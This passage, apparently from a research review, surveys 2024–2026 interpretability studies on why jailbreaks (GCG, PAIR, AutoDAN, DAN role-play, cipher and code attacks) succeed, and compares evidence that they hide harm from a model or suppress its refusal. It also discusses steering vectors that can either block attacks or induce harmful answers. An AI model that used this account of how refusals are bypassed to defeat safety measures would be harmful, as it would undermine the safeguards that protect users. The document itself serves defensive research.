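Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, found that a simple classifier separated jailbreaks from harmless prompts well in eight models. It would have struggled if jailbreaks simply looked the same as harmless prompts inside the model. They reduced each layer's activations across the whole prompt to 20 numbers and trained the classifier on those. Three of the models were base models, which have had no instruction training, three were instruction-tuned, one was a Llama model with its safety behaviour removed, and one was a Mamba model, which has a different architecture. Jailbreaks and harmless prompts were already easy to distinguish in the early layers.

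The base models and the modified Llama have little or no safety training for a jailbreak to defeat, so the classifier probably relied on something else, such as wording. Most of the jailbreaks were role-play prompts or instructions to override the rules, which are often recognisable from the text alone. The data included no GCG or PAIR attacks. They also included no separate group of plain harmful requests, so the experiment cannot show whether a jailbreak makes a request look less harmful.

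Kadali and Papalexakis caution that a layer where the two groups separate well may not cause the jailbreak. They also tried skipping the layers of the modified Llama where the classifier gave a high jailbreak score. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and preserved normal answers to 94 of 100 harmless prompts. However, they counted truncated or incoherent output as a stopped jailbreak, so the result does not show that skipping layers helped the model detect harm.

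*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) compares successful jailbreaks with refused requests, which is more informative. It studies vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. The first principal component separated harmless inputs from all harmful ones, including successful jailbreaks. The jailbreaks were also separate from the harmful inputs that the model refused, both on the principal-component plot and in the full activation space. The text of these requests was explicitly harmful, which may have made the harm easier to recognise than in a disguised request.

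*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (Wagle, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) conflicts most sharply with the acceptance direction. In its plots of Llama-2 7B, successful jailbreaks were between the harmful and harmless prompts at layer 5. They had moved towards the harmful prompts by layer 10 and were among them by layer 15.

These plots are weak evidence on their own. They show 150 prompts per category, but the attacks in the paper succeeded only 4 times out of 30 in one set and 42 out of 500 in another. Wagle and colleagues do not explain where the plotted successes came from or which token they measured.

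### Why the studies disagree

Differences between layers could reconcile some of these results. Lin and colleagues measured the final layer, while the last plot by Wagle and colleagues shows layer 15. The same request could look harmful midway through the model and closer to an accepted request at the end.

Other studies do not fit that sequence. In Vicuna, jailbreaks came closest to the harmless prompts in the middle layers and overlapped with the harmful ones later. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports a similar late shift for suffixes designed to evade a defence that reads activations. Prompts with these suffixes lay between the harmless and harmful groups at layer 18 but moved towards the harmful group by layer 32. The choice of layer therefore affects the result, but the pattern across layers differs between studies.

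Lin and colleagues and Gao and colleagues both measured the last token of the prompt, so token position cannot explain their disagreement, but it can matter a great deal elsewhere. *HARC* (2026) measured the harm signal for three attacks while the model read the prompt and while it answered. At the prompt, the signal was low for PAIR and for an attack that hides the request in code, but intact for a role-play prompt. During the answer, it was strong for PAIR and role-play and moderate for the code attack. A request can therefore look harmless to the model before it starts answering and harmful while it answers.

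The choice of reference prompts also affects the result. Lin and colleagues used closely matched prompts, whereas Gao and colleagues took their harmless and harmful prompts from different datasets, which probably differ in more than harm. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) tested this effect on a detector based on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The detector separated harmful prompts clearly from routine requests, but less clearly from borderline ones, such as a request to write an email asking someone for their login details.

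*TERM* (2026) plotted jailbreaks in Llama-3.1 8B alongside four different sets of harmless prompts, one of which consisted of maths problems. The layout changed depending on the set, but the jailbreak families were always spread over several regions and partly overlapped with the harmless prompts.

The projection is probably a larger source of disagreement. Lin and colleagues fitted their plane to the anchors alone. If jailbreaks differ from both groups in a way that the anchors do not differ from one another, projecting the activations onto the plane mostly removes that difference. Gao and colleagues included jailbreaks in making their maps, so the maps could show such a difference.

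The layout of a two-dimensional map can also change with the number of prompts. Gao and colleagues repeated an earlier analysis with t-SNE, a method that keeps close neighbours together but can distort larger distances. With 60 prompts per group, jailbreaks at layer 14 appeared between the harmful and harmless prompts, but with 500 per group they appeared on the harmful side. The researchers took this as an argument for larger samples, but it is also a reason to distrust the layout of such maps.

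Their claim that no linear boundary separates harmful from harmless prompts in most layers has the same weakness, because points that overlap on a map may be separable in the full space. *NeuroBreak* (2025) trained linear probes for harmfulness on full activations, and the probes' accuracy ranged from 76% in the shallow layers to 93% in the later ones.

*GUARD-SLM* (2026) applied t-SNE to last-token activations from three models, including Llama-2 7B. Jailbreaks generally lay further from harmless prompts than plain harmful requests did. This is the reverse of what the acceptance direction suggests, so results can differ even when the model and token are the same.

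The model itself is another likely cause. An appendix by Lin and colleagues applies their method to a later version of Vicuna-7B. Plain harmful requests averaged 14.5 units from the harmless centre, while successful GCG prompts averaged 31.7 units from the harmless centre and 2.6 from the harmful one. GCG succeeded on 99 of the 100 requests even though it moved prompts away from the harmless group.

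The plain requests in Vicuna were also closer to the harmless centre than to the harmful one, although the model refused about 96% of them in the main experiment. The acceptance direction is therefore a poor predictor of whether Vicuna will answer. Part of the conflict between the two 2024 studies may come from differences between Llama and Vicuna.

### What a "harmless region" can mean

Most of these findings become compatible once "closer to harmless" is separated into two measurements. Let $c_r$ and $c_a$ now be the harmful and harmless centres in the full activation space, a distance $D$ apart. Any activation $h$ can be written as

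$$h = c_r + t\,(c_a - c_r) + w,$$

where $t$ is the fraction of the way from the harmful centre to the harmless one, and $w$ is everything at right angles to that line. The distances to the two centres are

$$\lVert h-c_a\rVert=\sqrt{(1-t)^2D^2+\lVert w\rVert^2}, \qquad \lVert h-c_r\rVert=\sqrt{t^2D^2+\lVert w\rVert^2}.$$

Suppose the harmful and harmless centres are 10 units apart and a plain harmful request sits at the harmful centre. A jailbreak moves the request 80% of the way towards the harmless centre, but also 12 units sideways. Measured along the line between the centres, the request is now 2 units from the harmless centre. Its full distance from that centre is about 12.2 units, which is more than the original 10. It is also about 14.4 units from the harmful centre, so it could easily lie outside a sphere drawn around the harmful prompts.

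Three studies could measure the same request differently and all get correct results. One that measured only $t$ would conclude that the jailbreak had made the request look harmless. One that measured the distance from the harmful centre would conclude that the request had left the harmful region. One that used a classifier could distinguish the request from ordinary harmless prompts by its $w$.

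Successful jailbreaks in the Llama models often move towards harmless prompts along the acceptance direction, but they can remain distinct from them along other directions. The Vicuna results, and the plots that place successful jailbreaks among harmful prompts, suggest that this movement is not universal. Where it does occur, two families could have the same value of $t$ and completely different values of $w$. Similar positions along the acceptance direction are therefore weak evidence that two families first disturbed the same internal step.

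## Does an internal correction learned from one family stop the others?

If different jailbreak families disturb the same internal step, undoing the change that one family makes should also stop the others. Ball and colleagues tested this by computing the average change that each kind of jailbreak makes to a model's activations, then subtracting it while the model responded to other kinds. Nearly every correction stopped most of the other attacks. This is evidence that jailbreaks have something in common inside the model, but it doesn't show what they share.

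### Building the corrections

The researchers assembled 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. A type is narrower than a family; two of the types, for example, ask for the answer as an encyclopedia article. Most types came from Wei and colleagues. The researchers added others, including requests in Italian, payload splitting (which cuts a request into pieces for the model to reassemble) and two kinds of GCG suffix, one of them optimised separately for each request and model.

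The researchers left out Base64, ROT13 (a simple letter-substitution cipher), multi-turn attacks and attacks that need control of the system prompt. They kept some milder encodings, such as requests with the vowels removed, but computed no vectors for them because these attacks rarely worked. The steering results therefore provide almost no evidence about encodings, the family that seems most likely to disturb an earlier step.

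Four of the seven models, Vicuna 13B, Vicuna 7B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B, were susceptible to many of the jailbreaks. The other three, Llama 2 13B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.2 3B, resisted most of them. All seven date from 2023 or 2024.

The researchers computed a vector for each jailbreak type from 282 requests, comparing the plain and jailbreak versions at the last instruction token. They used a middle layer of each model, from layer 14 in the smallest to layer 20 in the largest. For each type that worked on a model, they usually selected 20 successful attacks that they had not used to build that type's vector. Because they selected only successful attacks, the success rate before steering was 100%. They reran these attacks once with each vector, subtracting it at every token. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, scored the new answers, and the researchers also checked them by hand.

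### How well the corrections transferred

The average cosine similarity between vectors was 0.49 to 0.66, depending on the model. If each vector is the sum of a common part and an unrelated part specific to its type, the common part accounts for about half to two-thirds of its squared length. Each type also had its own effects. In the 2024 version of the study, Ball and colleagues applied PCA to the individual activation differences and found that they clustered by jailbreak type. Even the GCG prompts formed a cluster, although each had a different suffix.

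The table shows the share of attacks that still worked after steering. Each vector's score is an average over all attack types tested on that model, and the range runs from the most effective vector to the least.

| Model | Attacks tested | Jailbreak vectors | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 260 | 0–13.1% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 260 | 0–13.9% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 240 | 0–0.8% | 61.3% |
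| MPT 7B | 280 | 0–10.7% | 71.4% |
| Llama 2 13B | 37 | 0% | 80.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37 | 0–5.0% | 85.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 50 | 8.9–17.8% | 57.2% |

These averages include attacks of the vector's own type, but that makes little difference. Leaving them out raises the worst figure for Vicuna 7B from 13.9% to 15.0%.

The vector from the request-specific GCG suffixes stopped all 760 attacks on which the researchers tested it, 700 of them from other types. Averaging over so many different suffixes may have removed most of what was peculiar to each one and left mainly what they had in common. The encyclopedia prompts all used the same wording around the request, so their vector may have kept more of the effects of that format. That vector was the least effective in Vicuna 13B and the second least effective in Vicuna 7B.

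Some pairs of types transferred poorly, and sometimes in only one direction. In MPT, 11 of 20 attacks that restricted the answer to short words still worked despite the vector from one encyclopedia prompt, but only 2 of 20 encyclopedia attacks still worked despite the short-word vector. Poor transfer could come from an unreliable vector even if the two types work the same way. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found that a vector tends to steer unreliably when the activation differences used to compute it point in different directions.

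The Llama results come from much less data. Few attacks worked on these models, so the researchers compared only two or three types in each. One of these types combined a hypothetical scenario, an instruction not to refuse and an optimised suffix. In Llama 3.2 3B, another of the three types was an instruction not to refuse, so transfer between those two was partly transfer within a family.

### How specific the corrections were

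The random vector's effects varied widely. In Vicuna 13B, it stopped none of the 20 attacks with an instruction not to refuse but all 20 distractor attacks. The model answered the distractor attacks with only a line break, so a falling success rate can mean either that the model has refused or that it has stopped working. Ball and colleagues report that most jailbreak vectors produced direct refusals, which is better evidence of a real correction than the success rate alone.

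A random vector is still a weak control. The study used the happiness and Italian vectors only in the similarity comparison, so it doesn't show how well an unrelated but meaningful vector would have stopped the attacks. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that vectors made with the same general method reliably change jailbreak success rates, partly because they interfere with refusal. Some of the transfer could come from this interference rather than from reversing anything specific to jailbreaks.

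The corrections also reduced the models' general ability. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by up to 2.8 percentage points in the Vicuna models and MPT, 5 points in the Llama models and 16 points in Qwen. Of the four susceptible models, Qwen also had the most attacks stopped by the corrections, which suggests that the edit was blunt. In one example, the steered Vicuna 13B refused to help with smuggling and then kept saying in different words that it was illegal. The researchers used a single layer and strength for each model and expect tuning these to reduce the damage.

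They also ran the reverse experiment, adding the vectors to the activations for plain harmful requests. With 70 requests per type, the vectors produced harmful answers 34–83% of the time in Vicuna 13B, 43–89% in Vicuna 7B, 27–93% in Qwen and 41–69% in MPT. A random vector produced harmful answers at most 19% of the time.

But the vectors' success rates differed from those of the original attacks. In Qwen, one jailbreak that hides the request among several poetry and prose tasks worked on 30% of requests, while adding its vector worked on 84%. In Vicuna 13B, a forced opening worked on 66% of requests and its vector on only 34%. The two tests used different numbers of requests, so the comparison is rough. Vectors that don't come from jailbreaks can also weaken a model's safety training. *Steering Externalities* (2026) found that steering a model to comply with harmless requests, or to answer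 in the JSON data format, made it more vulnerable to jailbreaks.

### Removing the harmfulness direction

Ball and colleagues next asked whether the common part was weaker recognition of harm by the model. They had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one with mostly the same words. Their harmfulness direction was the difference between the two sets' average activations at the last instruction token. Adding this direction could make models refuse harmless questions, so it may measure refusal as well as harm, which the next section examines.

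The researchers then removed the harmfulness direction from each jailbreak vector and steered with what remained, the residual vector. If the jailbreak vectors stopped attacks only by restoring harm recognition along that direction, the residual vectors should stop no more attacks than a random vector. The table gives the average share of attacks that still worked.

| Model | Full jailbreak vectors | Residual vectors | Random vector |
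|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3% | 48.0% | 66.2% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4% | 39.7% | 56.5% |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1% | 29.6% | 61.3% |
| MPT 7B | 4.5% | 6.6% | 71.4% |

The residual vectors were less effective in all four models, but still better on average than the random vector. The Llama results were similar. Attack success rose from 0% to 58.3% in Llama 2 13B and from 14.1% to 35.4% in Llama 3.2 3B. The paper also gives 35.4% for Llama 3 8B, but its detailed results for that model average 18.8%, so the summary figure is probably a mistake.

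Removing the harmfulness direction made the vectors only slightly less similar to one another. A small change in similarity is compatible with a large loss of steering power. Suppose two vectors of length 1 each have 0.2 of their squared length along the harmfulness direction, 0.4 in some other common component and 0.4 in parts peculiar to each type. Their cosine similarity before and after removing the harmfulness direction is

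$$\frac{0.2 + 0.4}{1} = 0.6 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.4}{0.4 + 0.4} = 0.5.$$

If refusal depends mostly on the harmfulness component, removing that component greatly weakens steering, even though the vectors still look much alike.

These results suggest that the jailbreak vectors share a useful component beyond the study's harmfulness direction, though its usefulness varies between jailbreak types. In Vicuna 13B, only 10.4% of attacks still succeeded against the residual short-word vector, but 67.7% succeeded against the residual distractor vector, slightly more than against the random one. In Qwen, 85.0% succeeded against the residual encyclopedia vector, compared with 61.3% against the random vector.

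MPT is the exception, because removing the harmfulness direction had little effect there. Its jailbreaks might work mainly by some other route, or the harmfulness direction might be a poor measure of harm in this model. Two findings give some support to the second explanation. The jailbreak vectors clearly opposed the harmfulness direction in the other susceptible models, but not in MPT. In the paper's example of steering MPT along this direction, the model gave a short disclaimer but still answered a harmless question about social change.

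A similar doubt applies to the other models. Ball and colleagues point out that a single direction may not capture everything a model represents about harm. The remaining common component could therefore contain harm recognition not captured by that direction, a signal closer to refusal, or both.

### Harmfulness reduction and attack success

The researchers also measured the cosine similarity between activations and the harmfulness direction as the models read each prompt. For plain requests, the similarity rose quickly towards the end and then tended to fall during the answer. Successful jailbreaks mostly had lower similarity at the end of the prompt. The reduction was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT.

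However, a larger reduction did not mean a more successful jailbreak. The distractor and poetry prompts produced the largest reductions, but the poetry prompts worked on only 33% of requests in Vicuna 13B. In Qwen, a role-play prompt with a comparatively small reduction worked on 96% of requests.

Where the activation was measured may explain part of this mismatch. The distractor and poetry prompts place the harmful request among harmless writing tasks, and both end with a harmless one. The activation at the last instruction token may look less harmful partly because the text just before it is harmless. Ball and colleagues repeated the analysis with a harmfulness direction averaged over all the instruction's tokens and reached similar conclusions, but they still compared the jailbreaks at the end of the prompt.

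The measurement also covered only successful attacks, so it can't show whether the successful prompts of a given type reduced harmfulness more than the failed ones did.

### Shared cause or final common pathway?

Ball and colleagues conclude that the jailbreaks share a mechanism, and that losing harm recognition is central to it but not all of it. Their transfer results are good evidence for a final common pathway in the susceptible models, but weaker evidence for a shared cause. As the two-number example showed, vectors can transfer in both directions between attacks that first disturb different steps. Ball and colleagues also kept subtracting the vector while the model wrote its answer, which could have pushed the model towards refusing without repairing what went wrong earlier.

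In an additional test on Qwen, corrections using the jailbreak vectors worked best at layer 20. At layer 4, between 62.5% and 73.8% of attacks still succeeded, compared with 76.7% for the random vector. The range fell to 0.4% to 23.3% at layer 15 and was 0.4% to 27.9% at layer 25. At layer 40, the model often just repeated single tokens.

This pattern fits a common step in the middle of the model. It doesn't rule out a shared cause, because the first disturbance could also occur in the middle layers, and steering generally works poorly in early layers. The published averages for layer 4 don't separate a vector's effect on its own type of attack from its effect on others. If a vector can't stop even its own type at an early layer, its failure on other types there shows little about whether they share a cause.

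Other evidence points towards a common late step. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) measured how strongly activations aligned with the refusal direction under six attacks, including GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR. All six reduced this alignment in most cases, by up to 83%. Removing the refusal direction alone sharply increased the success rate of plain harmful requests in four models.

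Coalson and Hong infer that the attacks succeed by suppressing a shared mechanism. But a drop along the refusal direction is expected whenever a model is about to comply, so it does not show what the attack disrupted first. The drop also does not occur with every attack, since *HARC* found that PAIR prompts still activated the refusal direction it measured.

### Tests on other models

No one seems to have directly repeated the pairwise experiment on text models released in 2025 or 2026. The closest newer studies test related forms of transfer, some in vision-language models. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* found that a correction estimated from one dataset also reduced attacks from two others, and that it transferred between categories of harmful content. Neither test necessarily crosses jailbreak families, because attacks in different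 datasets or categories can use the same technique.

*Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) comes closer to a cross-family test. Its steering vectors came from images with small adversarial changes, but they also reduced the success of text-only attacks in three models.

*Steering Beyond the Support* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found only partial transfer in a text model, a version of Mistral 7B. The paper used AlphaSteer, a defence that learns a correction from examples while trying to leave harmless prompts unchanged. The table shows AlphaSteer's results when the training jailbreaks came only from GCG and when they came from all six attacks. The scores are grades of how harmful the answers were, not attack success rates.

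| Attack | No defence | Trained on GCG | Trained on all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 63.3 | 8.8 | 8.2 |
| AutoDAN | 74.7 | 35.8 | 1.8 |
| GPTFuzz | 51.3 | 27.1 | 3.4 |
| PAIR | 62.9 | 38.5 | 7.8 |
| TAP | 65.5 | 41.3 | 7.2 |
| Few-shot examples | 40.6 | 18.8 | 6.8 |

GPTFuzz generates variations on jailbreak templates, and TAP, like PAIR, uses a language model to rewrite requests. Training on GCG alone reduced the average score for the other five attacks from 59.0 to 32.3. This is a substantial reduction for attacks the defence had not encountered, although Chen and colleagues describe it as a failure to generalise. Adding AutoDAN and GPTFuzz to the training data helped little with PAIR and TAP, whose scores stayed above 35.

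The weaker transfer does not necessarily contradict the results of Ball and colleagues. They subtracted a vector at every token for every prompt, so their method did not need to detect attacks. AlphaSteer's correction depends on the activation, so it may be too weak on unfamiliar attacks, even if a stronger correction would stop them.

Chen and colleagues also found that many different internal changes can cause a model to comply with harmful requests. Without using any jailbreak prompts, they searched for vectors that had large, consistent effects when added at an early layer. In Mistral, they found 512 vectors with an average cosine similarity of only 0.06. For a typical harmful request, 267 of these produced a harmful answer. This shows that compliance by itself is poor evidence of a shared cause. It isn't evidence that real jailbreaks vary as much, because the search favored vectors that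 differed from each other and had different effects at a later layer.

Attacks may also need different amounts of the same correction. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, studied Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma-2 9B. They computed a rejection direction by comparing plain harmful requests that each model refused with ones that it answered. Different jailbreaks lay at different points along this direction. The further a jailbreak lay from the refused requests, the stronger the steering had to be to make the model refuse. The researchers therefore set the strength $\lambda$ separately for each prompt from its position $p$ along the direction:

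$$\lambda = wp + b,$$

where they fitted $w$ and $b$ to examples. They added a second correction to limit refusals of harmless requests.

This defence stopped 82% of cipher attacks on Llama-3.1, 88% on Qwen2.5 and 75% on Gemma-2, whereas the undefended models stopped none. InferAligner, an earlier steering method, stopped 92% of GCG attacks on Llama-3.1 but no cipher attacks. The researchers adjusted their method using a small set of jailbreaks, so this was not a strict test on held-out families. The results still suggest that steering towards refusal can stop some of the encoded attacks missing from Ball and colleagues' study. They don't show that the model recognises the harm in those requests when it refuses them.

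## Do jailbreaks hide the harm from the model or stop it from refusing?

To refuse a harmful request, a model has to detect that the request is harmful and then refuse on that basis. A jailbreak could interfere with either step. The two proposed explanations are harm recognition suppression, in which the jailbreak keeps the model from detecting the harm, so nothing triggers a refusal, and refusal suppression, in which the model still detects the harm but answers anyway.

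If a successful jailbreak hides the harm from the model, the signals for harm and refusal in the model's activations should both be low. If it only suppresses refusal, the harm signal should stay high while the refusal signal falls. If some families hide the harm and others block only the refusal, they don't share a cause, though they may still lower the refusal signal through the same final step.

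### The case that jailbreaks hide the harm

In *JailbreakLens*, He, Xu and colleagues (2024) make the broadest case that jailbreaks suppress the model's recognition of harm. They tested seven attacks on Llama-2 7B and 13B, Llama-3 8B, and Vicuna 7B and 13B. The attacks included GCG, AutoDAN, GPTFuzz and PAIR. The other three were DeepInception, which nests the request in layers of fiction; ReNeLLM, which rewrites the request and places it inside another task, such as filling in a table; and CodeChameleon, which encrypts the request inside a programming problem.

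The researchers trained probes to distinguish harmful requests from harmless versions that GPT-4 had written. For example, a question about stealing personal information became one about protecting it. Each probe used the model's activations at the last token of the prompt in one layer. In Llama-2 7B, the probes' accuracy was close to 99% from about the tenth layer onwards.

He and colleagues then applied the probes to jailbreak prompts. In roughly the first ten layers, the probes assigned most of the attacks a high probability of being safe. They conclude that the attacks use different strategies but share a core mechanism, which is to mislead the model about whether a prompt is harmful.

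The early layers are weak evidence that jailbreaks hide the harm, because the probes become reliable only around the tenth layer. The probes are worse at separating plain harmful requests from harmless ones in the layers where they label jailbreaks safe most consistently. Most jailbreak prompts are also longer than the requests in the probes' training data and have a different structure, so a probe might label them safe just because they don't resemble a short harmful request.

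In the last ten layers, where the probes work well, the results differ by attack. In Llama-2 7B, ReNeLLM, CodeChameleon and DeepInception prompts still looked safe to the probes, but AutoDAN and PAIR prompts looked harmful up to the final layer. He and colleagues call AutoDAN and PAIR less deceptive. But if an attack works even though its prompts look harmful to the probe, either it doesn't depend on hiding the harm or the probe measures something other than harm.

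The probes' directions suggest that they measured whether the model would accept or refuse a request, rather than whether the request was safe. The researchers interpreted these directions with the logit lens, which multiplies an internal vector by the model's output matrix to show which words the vector favours. One of the three kinds of probe gave mostly meaningless fragments. For the other two, the safe end favoured words such as "Sure" and "certain", and the harmful end favoured "cannot". These are the opening words of acceptances and refusals, though He and colleagues take them as confirmation that the directions represent safety.

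The probes' training data could not have separated harm from refusal. The five models answered between 0% and 3% of the plain harmful requests, so the model was about to refuse nearly every harmful example. The probes also read the token from which a model generates its first word. A probe trained this way can reach 99% accuracy by detecting the coming refusal.

### What the attacks did to two attention heads

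He and colleagues also looked for the parts of the model that produce refusals. They measured how strongly each attention head and MLP pushed the output towards a word of refusal instead of a word of agreement. If $F_c(x)$ is the output of component $c$ on prompt $x$, its refusal score is

$$rs_c(x) = F_c(x) \cdot W_{\text{refuse}} - F_c(x) \cdot W_{\text{agree}},$$

where the two $W$ vectors are the output-matrix columns for the chosen words. In Llama-2 7B, these were "Sorry" and "Sure". One head at layer 21 contributed most to refusing harmful requests, and one at layer 26 contributed most to agreeing to harmless ones.

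The table shows how active these two heads were in Llama-2 7B. A value of 1 means normal activity, measured on plain harmful requests for the refusal head and on harmless requests for the agreement head.

| Prompt | Refusal head | Agreement head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 1.00 | −0.02 |
| Harmless request | −0.08 | 1.00 |
| GCG | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| PAIR | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| AutoDAN | 0.76 | 0.02 |
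| GPTFuzz | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| CodeChameleon | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| ReNeLLM | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| DeepInception | 0.10 | 1.00 |

The paper's results support the claim that every attack shifts the refusal signal, the agreement signal, or both, but not its stronger claim that every attack suppresses the first and strengthens the second. GCG and PAIR activated the agreement head but left the refusal head at full strength. AutoDAN and GPTFuzz weakened the refusal head but barely affected the agreement head. In Vicuna 7B, four of the seven attacks left the refusal head within about 1% of its normal activity.

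He and colleagues also found that prompts with safer probe scores tended to shift the two heads more, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 across the five models. They interpret this as a link between the model's perception of harm and its refusal circuit. However, they used the probe's direction to choose the words for finding and scoring the heads, so the two measures were likely to agree. Both may simply reflect the answer the model is about to give.

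*JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026), a revised version, defines harmfulness perception more narrowly, as the ability to separate harmful inputs from safe ones. This definition is closer to what a probe can show. But two groups of prompts can be separable just because the model is about to refuse one of them, so a jailbreak that reduces the separation could be hiding the harm or only suppressing the refusal. *JailbreakScope* still concludes that jailbreaks make the model treat malicious inputs as safe.

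### Separating harm from refusal

Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by studying harmful requests that models accepted and harmless requests that they refused, often because of alarming words in the request. The accepted harmful requests resembled other harmful requests at the last instruction token but resembled accepted requests at the last post-instruction token. The refused harmless requests resembled accepted harmless requests at the earlier token and refused harmful ones at the later token. The earlier token therefore mainly reflected harm, and the later one refusal.

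From these positions, the researchers defined two scores, which they call the model's beliefs about harmfulness and refusal. For a model with $L$ layers, let $h^l_{\text{inst}}$ and $h^l_{\text{post}}$ be a prompt's activations at layer $l$ for the last instruction token and the last post-instruction token. Each $\mu$ is the average activation of a reference group at the same layer and token. The scores are

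$$\Delta_{\text{harmful}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big[\cos\big(h^l_{\text{inst}}, \mu^l_{\text{harmful}}\big) - \cos\big(h^l_{\text{inst}}, \mu^l_{\text{harmless}}\big)\Big],$$

$$\Delta_{\text{refuse}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big[\cos\big(h^l_{\text{post}}, \mu^l_{\text{refuse}}\big) - \cos\big(h^l_{\text{post}}, \mu^l_{\text{accept}}\big)\Big].$$

For example, if a prompt's cosine similarity is 0.7 with the harmful average and 0.5 with the harmless one at every layer, its harmfulness score is 0.2. If jailbreaks work by suppressing harm recognition, a successful one should have negative scores for both harmfulness and refusal. If they work by suppressing refusal instead, its harmfulness score should be positive and its refusal score negative.

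In Llama-2 7B, the scores rose and fell together for refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones. But many accepted harmful requests still had positive harmfulness scores, and refused harmless requests had clearly negative ones.

These scores measure resemblance, so they don't show whether the model uses the information. To test that, Zhao and colleagues used the differences between these averages as a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. The two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama-2 7B. For comparison, activations for refused requests had an average similarity of 0.57 with the refusal direction.

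Adding either direction could make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama-3 8B, the harmfulness direction produced refusals 94% of the time and the refusal direction 100%, each at its best layer. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models, Llama-2 7B and Qwen2 7B. Since both directions can cause refusals, an ordinary refusal test cannot show what each one represents.

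This is why the researchers appended the question about harm mentioned earlier. In this reply inversion task, the right answer is "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" if it could not. A model that detected more harm should now answer "Certainly", even though it would normally refuse a harmful request. The table shows how steering affected Qwen2 7B. The other models gave similar results.

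| Steering edit | Request in question | Answer without steering | Effect of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add harmfulness direction | Harmless | No | Moves towards "Certainly" |
| Add refusal direction | Harmless | No | Mostly stays at "No" |
| Subtract harmfulness direction | Harmful | Certainly | Moves towards "No" |
| Subtract refusal direction | Harmful | Certainly | Mostly stays at "Certainly" |

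The results for the harmfulness direction are more convincing than those for the refusal direction. Adding the harmfulness direction can make the model refuse an ordinary request but say "Certainly" in this task, so it can't simply be making words of refusal more likely. The refusal direction might do only that, because when the researchers subtracted it from harmless requests, the model tended to answer "Certainly" even though the requests were no more harmful.

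The task measures a one-word answer to an explicit question about harm, so it doesn't prove that the same signal triggers refusals in normal use, where nobody asks that question. The researchers also found that harmfulness directions vary more across risk categories than refusal directions do, so a single average direction may miss some kinds of harm.

### Which signal each family lowers

Zhao and colleagues then computed both scores for successful jailbreaks that used GCG suffixes, handwritten-style templates or persuasive rewriting. Prompts with suffixes or templates generally had negative refusal scores, and some still had high harmfulness scores, which fits the idea that these jailbreaks suppressed refusal. Some persuasive prompts had negative harmfulness scores, which fits the idea that they suppressed the model's recognition of harm.

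The researchers also used the harmfulness score as a detector, labeling a prompt harmful if its score was positive. The detector's accuracy on successful jailbreaks shows how often the harm signal remained.

| Model | GCG suffixes | Templates | Persuasive rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100% | 100% | 41.6% |
| Llama-3 8B | 91.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 100% | 53.5% | 75.0% |

In the two Llama models, the harm signal nearly always remained under suffixes and templates but often disappeared under persuasion. In Qwen2, templates removed it more often than persuasion did. So the step that a jailbreak family disrupts can depend on the model, and attacks within one family can differ too. These percentages are rough because they depend on a cut-off of zero, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the best cut-off may be different.

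The suffix result is stronger than it may seem because the last instruction token of these prompts is part of the suffix, yet its activation still resembled those of harmful requests. The result also fits the earlier finding by Arditi and colleagues that a suffix reduced activation along the refusal direction in a small Qwen model.

Persuasion jailbreaks are harder to interpret because they change the request itself. The safety classifier Llama Guard 3 flagged at most 17.8% of the successful persuasive prompts as harmful. The rewriting may therefore hide the harm from most readers, or remove some of it, without specifically disrupting the model's ability to recognise harm.

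*HARC* measured refusal as well as harm for its three attacks on Llama-3.1 8B. The attacks were PAIR; DAN, a role-play prompt that tells the model to act as a character without restrictions; and CodeAttack, which presents the request as a code-completion task. *HARC* took the harm and refusal directions from the same token positions as Zhao and colleagues, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. The table shows results for successful attacks at layer 27, where the two directions were nearly perpendicular.

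| Prompt | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | Active | Active |
| DAN | Active | Suppressed |
| PAIR | Negative | Active |
| CodeAttack | Near harmless prompts | Near harmless prompts |

The results for DAN fit suppressed refusal, and those for CodeAttack fit suppressed harm recognition. PAIR fits neither, because the model's refusal signal was active even though its harmfulness signal was low. If these measurements are right, neither harm recognition nor refusal is the first thing that all three attacks disturb. The attacks could still share a cause at a step that these two signals don't capture.

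The two directions were most alike around layer 12, so the same measurement there would separate the two accounts less well. The measurements are also correlational. They show where successful prompts lie along the two directions, but not whether changing either signal would make the attacks fail.

The results were partly similar in Qwen2.5 7B. CodeAttack again overlapped with harmless prompts, and DAN lay closer to plain harmful requests than PAIR did. But the paper describes PAIR inconsistently in this model. One part reports moderate to high harmfulness and refusal signals, while another reports that PAIR drives the harmfulness signal negative in both Qwen and Llama. The low harmfulness signal for PAIR is therefore clear only in Llama.

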